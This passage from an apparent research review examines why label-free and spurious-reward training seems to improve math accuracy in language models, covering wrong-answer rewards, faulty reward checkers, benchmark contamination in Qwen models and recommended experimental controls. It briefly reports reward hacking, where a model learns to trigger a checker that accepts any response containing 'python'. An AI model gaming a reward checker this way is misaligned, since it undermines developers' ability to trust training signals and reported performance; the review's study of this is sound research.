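Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and put the answer on a marked line, the best score from 32 runs on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model had no problems to practice on, so it probably learned something general, such as how to lay out a solution or finish with a readable answer. They acknowledge that the model may simply have learned a more reliable way of generating answers it could already produce.

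### Why wrong answers can help

Unlike a random reward, a reward for a particular wrong answer carries some useful information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong answers come from largely correct reasoning, and that a response must contain a readable answer to earn the reward. Suppose that, of eight responses, three give the rewarded wrong answer, one gives the right answer and four break off without an answer. The three rewarded responses each get an advantage of +1.29, and the other five each get −0.77. The four responses with a readable answer then have an average advantage of +0.77, so training favors finishing, although it penalizes the right answer. On other questions, where the model's usual answer is right, accuracy rises because the model finishes more of its responses. This effect could also contribute to the transfer from problems whose majority answer was wrong.

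Some "wrong" labels may also be correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in reward checking. In one of them, 16.4% of the labels built from a model's wrong answers were correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the checker failed to recognize an equivalent answer.

Their main conclusion is that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Errors that a model learns to trigger can make training collapse, unlike random errors. In one arithmetic experiment, a model trained with a checker that accepted any response containing "python" reached only 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Yet Shao and colleagues improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding responses solely for containing that word. The covariance rule for traits explains the difference, because rewarding a habit improves accuracy only where the habit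 correlates with correct answers.

### What this means for label-free results

Much of the evidence for label-free training comes from the same models and benchmarks. TTRL's result on AIME 2024 came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RENT's from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Intuitor's result on MATH500 from Qwen2.5-3B. Two of the three models in the PowerFlow comparison were from the Qwen2.5-Math family. Newer Qwen models may also be contaminated, since Yan and colleagues found the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B.

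Shao and colleagues repeated TTRL on ten models with the original settings. It consistently helped the Qwen models but often failed to help the others, though different settings might have helped some of those. Contamination is less likely to explain label-free gains on generated puzzles and long additions, but those gains still need to be compared with gains from random rewards.

A convincing experiment would need several controls:

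- **Random and format-only rewards.** These runs should use the same questions, settings and number of updates as the method under test. The lay summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such baselines. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, majority labels added 5.7 points beyond random rewards, much less than the headline gain of 27.1. Most of RENT's gain on AIME 2024, by contrast, survived such a comparison.
- **Several model families.** At least one should have public pretraining data, so that researchers can search it for the test problems.
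- **Unseen problems.** These should be newly written or generated, and similar in kind to the original benchmark. Otherwise a change in the type of problem could look like the effect of removing contamination.
- **A fair starting score.** Researchers should try several prompts, with and without the chat template and worked examples, before training.
- **Repeated runs with a fixed stopping point.** In the OLMo experiment with eight runs, a single run would have had an even chance of showing a very large gain. Researchers should report the average of all runs and not pick runs or checkpoints by their test scores.
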